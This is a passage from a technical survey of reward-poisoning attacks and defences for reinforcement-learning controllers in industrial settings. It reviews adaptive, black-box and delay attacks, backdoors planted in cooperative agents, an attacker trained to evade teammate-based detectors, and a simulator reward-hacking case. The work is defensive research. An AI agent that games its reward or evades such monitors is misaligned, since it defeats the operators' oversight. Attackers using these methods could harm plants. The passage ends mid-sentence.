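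These results describe growth rates, and their constants are large. The theorem for uniform coverage includes a factor of $\exp(H)$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With 24 hourly steps, this factor is about 26 billion, so the bound is not useful for a day's operation unless the corrupted fraction is extremely small. The theorem for unilateral coverage has a smaller factor of $H^{5/2}$. Nika and colleagues report no experiments and list them as future work.

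An earlier paper from the same group, *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024), studies two agents with opposite interests. The error again grows in proportion to $\epsilon$ when the data has uniform coverage, and to $\sqrt\epsilon$ when the data covers only an equilibrium and departures from it by one player. Corruption of live data and games with other structures remained open questions.

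A limit on the fraction of corrupted records does not describe every attacker. The attack on the pumps' dataset that changed rewards by a total of 440 made small changes to 200 of the 400 records, which is exactly half and so outside the model. If rewards can range from −3 to 3, the attacker could instead change 19 records of joint schedule 1 from 3 to −3 and 37 records of joint schedule 2 from 0 to 3, for both pumps. This second attack affects only 14% of the records, with a total change of 450. Taking the median reward for each joint action would defeat it, since most records are still correct. The median would not stop the first attack, because every record for the two joint actions has moved by 1.1. An attacker with write access to the whole historian would presumably choose the first.

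### Making devices report truthfully

Some systems compute rewards from values that the devices report. When machines bid for electricity, for example, a controller could learn to submit false bids if they earn more. *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (Shao, Shimizu et al., 2025) studies this problem in a simulated market where households with solar panels and batteries trade power.

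Shao and colleagues start from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction. It sets payments so that a participant gains from a change in the allocation only as much as the whole market gains, which makes honest bidding a dominant strategy. But the auction has to find the best possible allocation, and small edge computers may not be able to do that within a trading interval. If the allocation they find achieves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the best total welfare, a participant may gain by lying. Shao and colleagues put this gain at no more than $(1-\alpha)C$, where $C$ limits how much any one device contributes to total welfare.

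The remedy is an immediate fine. The operator compares each bid with the device's true marginal value, and treats the bid as a misreport if the difference exceeds a tolerance. It detects a misreport with probability $p$ and then subtracts a penalty $\Pi$ from the device's reward in the same round. Lying does not pay on average if

$$\Pi>\frac{(1-\alpha)\,C}{p}.$$

With $\alpha=0.8$, $C=10$ and $p=0.8$, the penalty must exceed 2.5. If the operator catches only half the misreports, the penalty must exceed 4. The rule needs no record of past behaviour, which helps when devices often join and leave.

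Twelve learning agents behaved much as this predicts. When $\alpha$ was 0.8 or higher, over 90% of their bids were within the tolerance, but at 0.6 and below they learned to misreport. In a case near the boundary, a penalty of half the baseline failed, while one of twice the baseline worked reliably.

However, the limit $(1-\alpha)C$ does not follow from the stated assumptions, and its published proof is a single sentence. Suppose the best allocation is worth 100, the approximate method finds one worth 90 when everyone is honest, and a small device has $C=1$. If a false bid from this device leads the method to the best allocation, VCG payments give the device the entire improvement of 10, but the formula would cap its gain at 0.1. A safe penalty therefore has to be based on the market's total welfare instead of one device's share, and may be far larger. The simulations cannot show which basis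 is correct, because the required penalty is proportional to $1-\alpha$ with either one.

The assumption about monitoring is even harder to meet. In the simulation, the software knows every device's true value. A real operator who knew it would have little need to ask for bids. An operator could estimate it from the device's own sensors, but an attacker may have altered that data. An attacker who falsified the estimate would also get honest devices fined. Misreports within the tolerance go unpunished, and many small ones could add up.

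The scheme is designed for selfish devices, which try to maximise their own reward. An intruder who has taken over someone else's battery doesn't pay the fine, so the penalty can at most shorten the time before the owner notices the intrusion.

### Clipping, physical limits and cross-checks

Plants can also apply simple checks to rewards and readings before any agent learns from them. These checks don't require a model of the attacker, but each stops only the attacks its rule excludes.

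Clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest value in that range. Suppose pump A has 100 records, each with a reward of 3, and an attacker changes one reward to −1,000. The average falls to −7.03. Clipping rewards to between 0 and 3 brings the average back to 2.97, so the attack fails. Clipping does not stop the 440-point attack on the pumps' dataset, because the altered rewards stay inside the range. It can also do harm when there is no attacker. If a dangerous pressure should earn a penalty of −50 and the software clips it to 0, the agent can no longer distinguish a near-accident from ordinary energy waste.

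A physical-limit check tests whether readings are consistent with the physical laws that connect them. A pump that moves 0.1 cubic metres of water per second against a pressure difference of 500 kilopascals delivers 50 kilowatts to the water. Suppose it draws 80 kilowatts on the wasteful schedule, and an attacker wants that schedule to look efficient. A false reading of 40 kilowatts would imply an impossible efficiency of 125%, so the check would reject it. A false reading of 60 kilowatts would imply 83%, which is believable for a large pump, so the attacker could still hide a quarter of the power consumption. Tighter limits, based on the pump's own test data, would reduce the amount an attacker could hide but would also reject more correct readings as the pump wears.

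Cross-sensor redundancy would catch this second false reading if the site had a main electricity meter. The software would subtract the other machines' consumption from the main meter's reading and find 80 kilowatts where the pump's meter reports 60. The comparison is only as accurate as the other machines' readings, and errors in a dozen meters might easily hide a 20-kilowatt difference. It also fails if the main meter's and pump meter's readings pass through a computer that the attacker controls, because the attacker can lower both by the same amount. Before adding a sensor for this purpose, an engineer should find out which cables, computers and accounts it will share with the sensor it is meant to check.

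## Experiments that poison rewards in simulated tasks

Most theorems about poisoning do not cover neural networks, so researchers have tested false rewards on agents that use neural networks, mostly in games and simulated robots. The earliest experiments attacked a single agent, and the agent in the first one learned with a simple table instead of a neural network.

### Attacks that follow the learner's progress

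In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) attacked a Q-learning agent, which keeps a table with a Q value for every state and action and corrects one value after each step. The agent moves along a row of five positions. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the right-hand end gives a reward of 1, so the agent should always move right. The attacker wants it to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end. The attacker knows the task, can read the agent's table, and can change each reward by up to a fixed limit.

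A non-adaptive attacker always makes the same change for the same move, while an adaptive attacker also takes the current table into account. Zhang and colleagues counted the steps, out of 100,000, on which the agent had not adopted the target policy. Over 1,000 runs, the average was 9,430 steps for a non-adaptive attack and 30.4 for an adaptive one, but the adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1, compared with 0.2 for the non-adaptive attacker. With a limit of 1 for both, the best adaptive attack took 13 steps and the non-adaptive attacks were still far slower. With a limit of 0.1, the adaptive attacks lost their advantage.

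The adaptive attack is faster because it leads the agent to the place where the attacker wants to change its behaviour. An agent that has learned to move right rarely visits the left-hand end, so a non-adaptive attacker has to wait until random exploration takes the agent there. The adaptive attacker first alters rewards along the way to make the agent walk left. On a 10 by 10 grid, a hand-designed adaptive attack took about 1,000 steps to install the harder of two target policies. After a second learning program refined the attack, it took about 500. When that program designed the attack from scratch, the attack never achieved all the target actions. Each result comes from 20 runs.

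The paper also gives a limit below which the agent eventually learns the correct policy despite the attack:

$$\Delta_1=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\times(\text{smallest lead in Q value of a best action over the next best}).$$

Suppose pump B stays on schedule 1, so that pump A earns 3 from schedule 1 and 2 from schedule 2. With $\gamma=0.9$, pump A is certainly safe if the attacker can change each reward by less than 0.05. A matching formula guarantees that an attack exists if the attacker can change each reward by more than 0.95. In fact, slightly more than 0.5 is enough, because the attacker can lower the reward for schedule 1 and raise the reward for schedule 2 by that amount. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. This helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same, so multiplying all the rewards by ten does not help against an attacker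 who can report any value in the permitted range.

### Attacking without knowing the algorithm

An outsider is unlikely to have access to the agent's table. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) describes an attack that does not require this access. The attacker sees only the current state, action and reward, and knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment responds to actions.

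The attacker first picks a random policy. In the first version of the attack, it subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the agent's action is close to the one the random policy would choose. The agent learns to avoid those actions, and some of them will be the right ones. For a single choice between two schedules, the attack works half the time. If a controller faces ten such choices and must get all ten right, the attack fails only when the random policy misses every correct action, which happens once in 1,024 attempts. The second version penalises all the other actions instead, so the agent learns to imitate the random policy.

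Both versions need few changes because the agent soon stops taking the penalised actions. The researchers allowed the attacker to alter between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps. They used six learning algorithms and eight standard tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making simulated robots run. They repeated each experiment ten times. The baseline altered rewards at random times.

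The random baseline usually left the agent's performance close to normal, whereas the two attacks usually lowered it substantially. Each run was scored by the best policy the agent found during training, so these results are conservative estimates of the damage. The attacks sometimes failed, as in the landing task with one form of deep Q-learning, and neither attack was better than the other in every task. They also can't be used to teach the agent a policy with a specific purpose.

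The attack alters only a small share of steps, but each change is large. Xu, Zeng and Singh set the size of each change above the difference in average reward per step between the best and the worst policy. In the pump game, that difference is 3, so the attack would turn a reward of 3 into a negative number. A range check could catch this, but it should raise an alarm instead of only clipping the value to 0, which would still make schedule 1 look worse than schedule 2.

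### Poisoning a wireless controller when its critics disagree

Later attacks became more selective about timing. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *When Critics Disagree*, describe earlier methods that steer an agent towards a chosen policy without knowledge of the agent's algorithm, and others that alter rewards mainly while the agent is exploring. Their own attack targets the moments when the agent is least certain of an action's value.

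The task is closer to industrial networking than a game is. A simulated radio transmitter shares a frequency band with licensed users, and a panel of reflectors directs its signal around an obstacle. One agent sets the transmission power and adjusts the reflectors, and its reward is the data rate. The agent learns through soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains two critics and relies on the lower of their estimates.

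The attacker can read both critics' estimates and measures the gap between them at each step. If the gap is larger than at least three quarters of the last 200, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount $\delta$ from the reward with probability $p$. With $p=0.5$ and $\delta=1.5$, this affects roughly one step in eight and lowers the reward by about 0.19 per step on average.

Over ten runs, this attack reduced the data rate more than a baseline that altered rewards on every second step. It also reduced the rate more than an attack triggered by exploration, which weakened as the agent explored less. Increasing the number of reflectors from 6 to 16 clearly improved the rate in clean training, but much less under attack. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of values. In one plot, the measured quantity is labelled as the reward in the caption but described as the rate in the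 text. If that plot shows the poisoned reward, part of the drop is just the amount the attacker subtracted.

The main obstacle to using this attack on a plant is that the attacker must read the critics' estimates at every step. Someone who can do that probably already has access to the training computer, where changing the reward code would be simpler. The attack could still be useful to such an intruder, because a few irregular changes are harder to notice than a permanent one. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), which also proposes a defence, uses a cruder rule for a similar network: the attacker inverts or shrinks the reward whenever the agent is doing well.

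### Genuine rewards at the wrong time

An attacker can also prevent learning without changing any reward value. In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) gave the attacker control of the scheduler, the software that decides when each computation runs. The attacker can delay a reward by up to eight steps, release rewards out of order or drop them. It can read the learner's memory but cannot write to it.

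The learner was a deep Q-learning agent that played two Atari games, Pong and Breakout. After normal training, it played both very well. Under attack, it scored close to −21 in Pong, losing almost every point, and close to 0 in Breakout. Releasing the stored rewards at random or delaying them by a constant eight steps did as much damage as the attack that the researchers had trained. Agents that had already learned to play well also lost their skill if they continued training with badly timed rewards.

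Teaching the agent a particular behaviour was harder. The researchers chose "do not move" as the target action in states where a good player would move. Both their trained attack and a simple rule made the agent choose this action far more often than random or constant delays did. The rule released a high stored reward when the agent preferred the target action and a low one otherwise.

Sarkar and colleagues then tested a basic safeguard, using time stamps to let the learner reject rewards that arrive out of order. The attacker could then only drop rewards or delay them, but the Pong agent still scored about −20. Checking the order doesn't prevent the attack because rewards can arrive in order and still be attached to the wrong actions.

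This matters for industrial networks because their delays can vary without any attacker. A busy gateway may deliver one reward after 50 milliseconds and the next after two seconds. If the learner pairs each reward with its latest action, heavy traffic can corrupt its training data in much the same way. A better protection is to label each reward message with the number of the step it belongs to and have the learner wait for that message before using the step. Delays then slow learning but do not match rewards to the wrong actions. The device that measures the result has to attach and sign the number, since an attacker who controls the scheduler could otherwise relabel the messages.

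Delaying rewards by eight steps may do less harm in an industrial plant than in these games. Pong restarts from a similar position after every point, so when a late reward arrives, the screen looks much the same whether the agent won or lost the point. A tank's level, by contrast, still reflects what the pumps did eight steps earlier, so the agent has some chance of linking the late reward to its cause. Nobody has shown how large this difference is, and the experiments cover only one family of learning algorithms.

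### Reaching a team through one member

Learners in a cooperative team depend on each other, so an attacker may need to corrupt only one of them. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites One4All, an attack in which Zheng and colleagues (2023) poisoned a cooperative team by manipulating one agent.

*A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a backdoor attack that gives one agent in a team a false reward. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. In the experiment, eight agents each control a soldier in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark based on a video game. They learn with VDN or QMIX, two algorithms that estimate the team's value by combining a separate value for each agent. The trigger is a pattern in the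 position of an enemy soldier relative to the corrupted agent's soldier.

The attacker poisons 5% of the training episodes, altering the reward to teach one agent to harm the team for 20 steps after the trigger. The attack succeeded in 91.6% of cases, while the team's performance without the trigger changed by 3.7%. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) later attacked teams trained with MAPPO, the multi-agent form of PPO, as well as VDN and QMIX.

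Testing with a trustworthy reward exposes an ordinary poisoned policy, but a policy with a backdoor passes unless the trigger happens to occur during the test. To plant a backdoor, however, the attacker needs control over part of the training, which would suit a supplier who delivers ready-trained controllers better than an intruder who can alter a few messages.

### False incentives between robots

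Some teams let their members reward each other. Each robot $j$ then learns from its own reward from the environment plus the incentives that the other robots send:

$$r_j=r_j^{\text{env}}+\sum_{i\ne j}r_{i\to j}.$$

In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a dishonest robot in a team of robots. Their main task, Escape Room, ran in the robot simulator Gazebo. A robot receives a reward of 10 for leaving through a door and loses 1 for moving. The door opens only while a given number of other robots hold a lever. The honest robots use Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), an algorithm that learns which incentives to send. The dishonest robot knows the task as well as its teammates do and needs no access to their software. The researchers ran each experiment ten times.

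In the clearest reward attack, the dishonest robot sends every other robot an incentive of 50 at each step, whatever the recipient does. The robots had some success as a team during the first 1,800 episodes, while they were still exploring, and almost none afterwards.

Nikkhoo and colleagues say this happens because the constant reward reduces the learning update to zero, but that explanation is incomplete. If pump A received an extra 50 for either schedule, it would earn 53 and 52, and schedule 1 would still lead by 1. Two other effects probably matter more. Large rewards make each update noisier, so the lead of 1 is hard to detect. If leaving ends the episode, a robot also loses more in future payments of 50 than it gains from the exit reward of 10. The robots accepted any incentive without a check, so a cap of 10 would have blocked this version of the attack.

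The dishonest robot can also manipulate the team through its own behaviour. The results depended on whether the team had a robot to spare.

| Behaviour of the dishonest robot | Two robots, both needed | Four robots, all needed | Four robots, one to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores incentives from others | Team learns in 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 | Not reported | Team learns in 10,500 episodes instead of 14,000 |
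| Does nothing | Team fails | Team fails | Team succeeds |
| Minimises its own reward | Team fails | Team fails | Team succeeds |

In the first row, a selfish robot surprisingly helped the team. The extended version of *PIMbot* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that honest robots waste time adjusting to each other's changing incentives, and that a robot that ignores incentives gives the others a stable partner to adapt to.

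The extended version adds an attack that continually adjusts the balance between earning more than the other robots and changing the team's total reward. The researchers tested it on teams that used Reciprocators, a newer algorithm designed to encourage cooperation. Without an attack, the Escape Room teams succeeded more than 80% of the time. Under attack, their success rate fell almost to zero when all four robots had to take part and below 30% when the team had a spare robot. A spare robot protected the LIO team against an idle member but gave the Reciprocators team little protection against one that actively interfered, although the two results are not directly comparable because the algorithms differ.

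In a third task, Stag Hunt, agents earn 5 each if they all hunt a stag together, while any agent can earn 1 by hunting a hare alone. The attack pushed the success rate towards zero in teams of two, three and four. This result is weak evidence about the effect of corrupting rewards, because the rules make success impossible if any agent doesn't hunt the stag. The attack had almost no effect on LIO teams in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

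For a plant, the important question is whether the process can run without a given machine. Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest redesigning tasks to rely on fewer robots, letting a central unit manage the exchange of incentives, or making agents explore without depending on each other's messages. They did not test these ideas.

### A false reward for the whole team

Choi, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe an attack on a reward that all the agents share. The paper is a late-breaking report for a robotics conference and is very preliminary. Up to ten simulated four-legged robots use PPO or SAC to learn to walk towards a target. Each robot earns between 0 and 1 per step for walking well, and 1 more for touching the target. The attacker adds a cube to the arena, and whenever one robot touches it, every robot receives 100.

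The report describes a planned comparison with clean training for single robots and for teams, but its results table is empty, its figures are placeholders, and it doesn't give the number of runs. No published data therefore supports the claim that the robots abandon walking and rush to the cube. A second project page, also titled *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describes small, well-targeted changes to rewards, which is hard to reconcile with a bonus 100 times the normal reward.

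The effect on a team is also less obvious than the report suggests. Touching the cube once gives as much reward as 100 steps of perfect walking, so a single robot has a strong reason to look for it. In a team of ten, however, a robot often receives this reward because another robot touched the cube, regardless of its own actions. This may make the robots' learning erratic instead of teaching them all to seek the cube. The missing results are needed to tell which effect is stronger.

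The paper describes the attack as physically realisable, but a cube in a real arena yields no reward unless the reward code counts it. An attacker would have to change that code or find an object that it already wrongly counts as valuable.

### Shared and private rewards as targets

These experiments show that the two arrangements have different weak points, but not which is safer, because none of them tests the same team under both arrangements with the same attack budget.

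When agents share one reward, a false value reaches all of them, and comparing their rewards will not expose it because they all received the same number. Private rewards are harder to poison all at once, but incentives, which are rewards that agents give each other, remove much of this protection. In a team of ten robots that reward each other, one dishonest member can alter the rewards of the other nine without breaking into any of them.

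Even isolated private rewards may not contain the damage. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* proves that, in a class of games with a single equilibrium, an attacker who alters only one agent's rewards can draw the whole group away from that equilibrium. The total change to the rewards grows more slowly than time. The paper also finds a trade-off between how fast algorithms converge and how much corruption they tolerate, so the fastest learner for a plant may also be fragile.

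### What games and robot simulators leave out

A simulated agent can fail thousands of times without harm. The fastest Escape Room team needed 10,500 episodes to learn. If each episode took an hour in a plant, learning would take more than 14 months, and operators would stop the controller long before then. This kind of reward poisoning is therefore more plausible against the simulator where a controller trains than against the running plant.

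Games also compute the true reward exactly, whereas a plant has to infer it from meters that drift, fail and sometimes give conflicting readings. These errors may make a small false change easier to hide, but they could also weaken an attack that depends on precise changes. Game scores leave out damaged equipment and spoiled product, and the experiments omit the interlocks and operators that might intervene before a bad policy does harm.

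Agents can learn to exploit a simulator's faults without any attacker. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case from the StarCraft benchmark in which the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy shields. Some shields regenerate, and the agents learned to exploit this for extra reward instead of winning the battle. After the designers corrected the fault, the agents found a way to break the simulator itself. The case shows that a strange policy in a simulator does not prove poisoning, although the backdoor experiment used only marines, which have no such shields.

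Some work has moved closer to physical machines. Li and colleagues measured how much computing their attack required on a small computer of the kind used in robots. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) reports a successful attack on a swarm of real robots, in which one robot's behaviour misled the others. This result supports the idea that one bad member can mislead a physical team, but it does not test whether false rewards can do the same, because the attack did not alter any rewards.

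## Experiments with detection and robust training

One misbehaving robot can mislead a whole team, so some researchers have built detectors that its teammates can use to monitor it. Others have trained agents on false rewards in advance, or filtered out suspicious rewards before the agents learn from them. All of these experiments took place in simulation.

### What a detector can monitor

A detector can monitor the reward values, the learning process or the agents' behaviour. Suppose pump B stays on schedule 1 and an attacker lowers pump A's reward for that schedule from 3 to 2.45. A detector with an independent estimate of the true reward finds a difference of 0.55 throughout the attack.

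During learning, the same attack appears as a prediction error. Pump A's critic predicts 3, so the first false reward produces an error of −0.55. If the critic then closes a tenth of the gap at each step, the error's magnitude falls below 0.07 after 20 steps, although the attack continues. An attack that begins before the critic has learned anything produces no such jump. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* mentions a method by Bouhaddi and Adi that combines training in several environments with variance-based detection, but rates its computing requirements as high.

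Behaviour is easier to monitor from outside. If pump A switches to the wasteful schedule, the other controllers can detect the change without access to its rewards or software.

### Predicting what a teammate will do

At a 2023 conference, Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented a detector for teams that have finished training. An attacker takes control of one agent's actions, or feeds it false observations so that it acts wrongly. The other agents have to notice this from their own observations. The method has four steps:

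1. The researchers train the team and then fix its policies.
2. They run the team normally for 20,000 episodes. From these, they train a recurrent neural network for each pair of agents $i$ and $j$. A recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier inputs, so it can use everything that agent $i$ has observed so far in the episode. Its output is a probability $p_t(a)$ for each action $a$ that agent $j$ might take next.
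3. During operation, agent $i$ compares agent $j$'s actual actions $a_t$ with these probabilities. It calculates a normality score over the last $w$ steps:

$$c_t=\frac1w\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t}\log\frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_a p_l(a)}.$$

4. If the score falls below a threshold, agent $i$ raises an alarm about agent $j$. In the tests, one agent's alarm was enough.

Suppose the network gives pump A a 90% probability of running schedule 1. Running schedule 1 adds 0 to the sum, and running schedule 2 adds log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. Three wasteful choices in ten steps give a score of −0.66. If the network gives both schedules equal probability, either choice adds 0. This avoids false alarms about an unpredictable agent, but the detector also cannot detect when such an agent misbehaves.

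Kazari and colleagues measured detection accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more abnormal to the detector than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They tested detection in two StarCraft battles, a chase with three hunters, and a foraging task in which five agents collect food on a grid.

| AUC | StarCraft, 5 agents | StarCraft, 10 agents | Chase | Foraging |
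|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls the actions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Attacker falsifies observations | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

Detection was also fast. In the ten-agent battle, which can last 150 steps, the alarm came within ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. Detection took up to about 20 steps when the attack began at a random moment. In the chase, it took up a larger share of the 25-step episode because the hunters' opening moves are almost random.

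### An attacker who knows the detector

The attackers in the table made no attempt to hide. Kazari and colleagues therefore trained another attacker that knows the predictions and receives the reward

$$r_t=-R_t+\sum_i\lambda_i z_{i,t},$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward and $z_{i,t}$ is the log ratio that teammate $i$ calculates at that step. The weights $\lambda_i$ determine how much damage the attacker gives up to avoid detection.

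In three of the four tasks, an attacker that behaved normally enough to escape detection did less damage. But in foraging, one attacker did as much damage as the attacker that ignored the detector, and the team caught it in only about 20% of episodes. The AUC of 0.979 for the same task therefore gives little indication of how well the detector catches an informed attacker.

Kazari and colleagues give two possible reasons. The agents' observations may overlap too little for the agents to predict each other, or the task may require such exact cooperation that a small deviation makes the task fail. Both could occur in a plant. Controllers at opposite ends of a pipeline share few observations, and a robot that hands over a part slightly late may make the transfer fail.

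The paper also proves an upper limit on the damage from any attack whose expected score stays above the threshold. To calculate this limit, the defender must find the best solution to a simplified version of the attacker's problem. A learning program may find a good solution that isn't the best, so the damage measured in the experiments is not a guaranteed maximum.

### Valves, voltages and other continuous actions

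Many industrial controllers set continuous values, such as a valve opening or a voltage. The 2023 method can handle such actions only by dividing each range into intervals, and the network needs one output for every combination of intervals. This number grows quickly: nine action values with three intervals each require 19,683 outputs.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to 54. Their network predicts a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for the teammate's action, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariance matrix describes how much each action value varies and which values tend to move together. The score for an action $a$ is

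$$z=-\tfrac12(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).$$

If the prediction is right, $z$ has a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of action values. These numbers stay the same however the situation changes, so the detector only has to check whether the average score has shifted. It does this with CUSUM, a standard method that adds up deviations over time. For unusually low scores, the running sum is

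$$c_t=\max\Big\{0,\;c_{t-1}+\frac{-d/2-z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}}-w\Big\}.$$

Here $w$ is an allowance for normal variation. A second sum does the same for unusually high scores, and the detector raises an alarm when either sum passes its threshold.

If the network predicts a valve opening of 40% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the valve opens to 45%, the score is −3.1. With $w=0.5$, this step adds 3.2 to the sum. Normal actions lower the sum on average, so it usually returns to 0. A working controller shows some variation, so the other sum would flag a valve that always opened exactly as predicted.

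The researchers tested four tasks with 500 episodes per attack: walking robots that carry a package, a chase, a chase with forests to hide in, and a row of pistons that move a ball. The table below gives the AUC. The percentages in brackets compare each attack's damage with that of the attack trained only to minimise the team's reward. They are calculated from the team rewards in the paper.

| Attack | Walkers | Chase | Chase with forests | Pistons |
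|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to do damage | 0.996 (100%) | 0.993 (100%) | 0.995 (100%) | 0.999 (100%) |
| Also trained to avoid detection | 0.954 (81%) | 0.968 (88%) | 0.912 (69%) | 0.876 (61%) |
| Random actions | 0.995 (66%) | 0.843 (91%) | 0.677 (66%) | 0.997 (18%) |
| Small changes to normal actions | 0.674 (32%) | 0.653 (31%) | 0.884 (27%) | 0.581 (9%) |

The detector recognised the most damaging attack almost perfectly in every task. In the chase with forests, however, random actions did two-thirds of the maximum damage, and the detector's AUC against them was only 0.677. This result, from Kazari and colleagues' own experiments, does not support their conclusion that only attacks with very limited effects can escape detection.

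A detector with an AUC of about 0.9 can also miss most attacks when false alarms are kept rare. If the scores of clean and attacked episodes followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 30% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1% per episode.

When agents monitored their own observations instead of their teammates' actions, the detector's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.61 in the two tasks tested. The detector still worked when the attacker controlled two agents, but its performance depended heavily on $w$. Against random actions by a walking robot, the AUC was 0.99 with $w=0.5$ and 0.55 with $w=1$. This setting would be hard to choose at a plant without examples of real attacks.

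The Gaussian assumption can also fail. Suppose a valve is always either 20% or 80% open, and its neighbour cannot predict which. The fitted bell curve peaks at 50%, so an opening of 50% receives the best possible score although the controller never chooses it. The sum for high scores would pass its threshold only after a long run of such openings.

### When the whole team has learned the wrong policy

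Both detectors learn what is normal from the team itself, which is the main objection to them. If an attacker poisons the rewards during training and both pumps learn the wasteful schedule, the predictors learn to expect that schedule. The detectors then give every wasteful choice a score of about 0. If an engineer later corrected pump A, the detector would raise an alarm about the corrected pump. Detectors trained on contaminated plant data have a similar weakness.

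Neither paper tests reward poisoning. In both, the researchers trained the team on genuine rewards and started the attack after the policies were fixed. The high AUC values are therefore evidence that teammates can detect a hijacked agent, but not that they can detect reward poisoning.

A backdoor might be an exception. If its trigger never occurred while the predictors were being trained, the harmful behaviour could look abnormal. The poisoned StarCraft agent described earlier misbehaved for 20 steps at a time, and the 2023 detector often needed fewer than ten. The detector might therefore catch such an agent while it is still misbehaving, but nobody has yet shown this.

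Engineers could also train the predictors on a reference team from a protected simulator and use them to monitor the team in the plant. The predictors would then flag a team that had learned the wasteful schedule, but also one that had learned something better than the reference. Monitoring is harder when the controllers keep learning, because ordinary improvements cause false alarms if the engineers never update the predictors, while regular updates gradually train the predictors to accept slow poisoning as normal.

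### Training an agent against attackers

Robust training does not require recognising an attack. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) applies it to an agent that learns in context. Such an agent contains a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, which reads a list of past states, actions and rewards and chooses the next action. Its parameters stay fixed after training, but it adapts to a new task as the list grows. Unlike an agent with an ordinary fixed policy, it can therefore be misled by false rewards after training.

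At each step, the agent receives the attacker's reward $r^\dagger$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and the true reward $\bar r$ otherwise. The researchers started with a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns from examples to predict the best action. They sampled 200 tasks and gave each its own attacker. In every training round, the attackers learned to reduce the agent's true reward, with a penalty for exceeding their budget. The agent learned to choose the right action from the poisoned list, using correct answers supplied by the researchers.

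The simplest test had five actions with average rewards between 0 and 1, and the attacker altered 40% of the rewards. The table below gives the regret (lower is better) over 500 steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Attack trained against this method | Random shifts | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT without it | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
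| Trimmed-mean method | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training reduced the regret under a trained attack by more than half. However, random shifts in the rewards hurt the adversarially trained agent more than the attack designed for it did. That attack was therefore not the most damaging one within the attackers' budget, and 24.2 is not the worst-case regret.

The trimmed mean may have performed poorly because it discards low genuine rewards along with the false ones. To withstand 40% false rewards, the method discards 40% of the values at each end. If the attacker raises 40 of 100 rewards far above the rest, the method removes those 40, but it also removes the lowest 40 of the 60 genuine rewards. With a standard deviation of 0.3, as in these experiments, the average of the remaining 20 is about 0.33 too high, which is enough to make a mediocre action look like the best one.

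The agent also needs to train against the right type of attacker. When an agent trained only against fixed shifts faced an adaptive attacker, which changes its false rewards in response to the agent's past actions, regret rose to 88.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1 but increased regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

The advantage was largest when the tasks shared a common structure. In one test, two hidden numbers determined the average rewards of all ten actions, and the trained agent's regret under attack was about 2.5, compared with about 35 for a method designed to resist corruption. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the agent learns which reward patterns are plausible and gives little weight to the others. In the theory of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, shared features protect a learner in a similar way.

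In a small grid world, adversarial training raised the reward under attack from 143.5 to 242.2 but lowered the reward without an attack from 306.8 to 267.4. A plant would have that reduction in normal operation every day, even if no one ever attacked it.

The need for correct answers is the biggest practical obstacle. In the five-action test, replacing a random 30% of them with the second-best action raised the regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2. Engineers could calculate good answers in a simulator, but only for processes they can already model well. The method also requires clean training data, and the researchers tested it on one agent at a time. In a team, each agent would have to distinguish false rewards from real changes caused by its teammates' learning.

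### Filtering rewards in a radio network

The defence in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* is much simpler. It also protects a single agent, in a radio task like the one Tashman and Cherkaoui attacked. The attacker reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the agent's recent performance exceeds a threshold.

The defence starts with ten rewards that the researchers assume to be clean, and calculates their mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. It clips each later reward to between −2 and 2 and applies the rule

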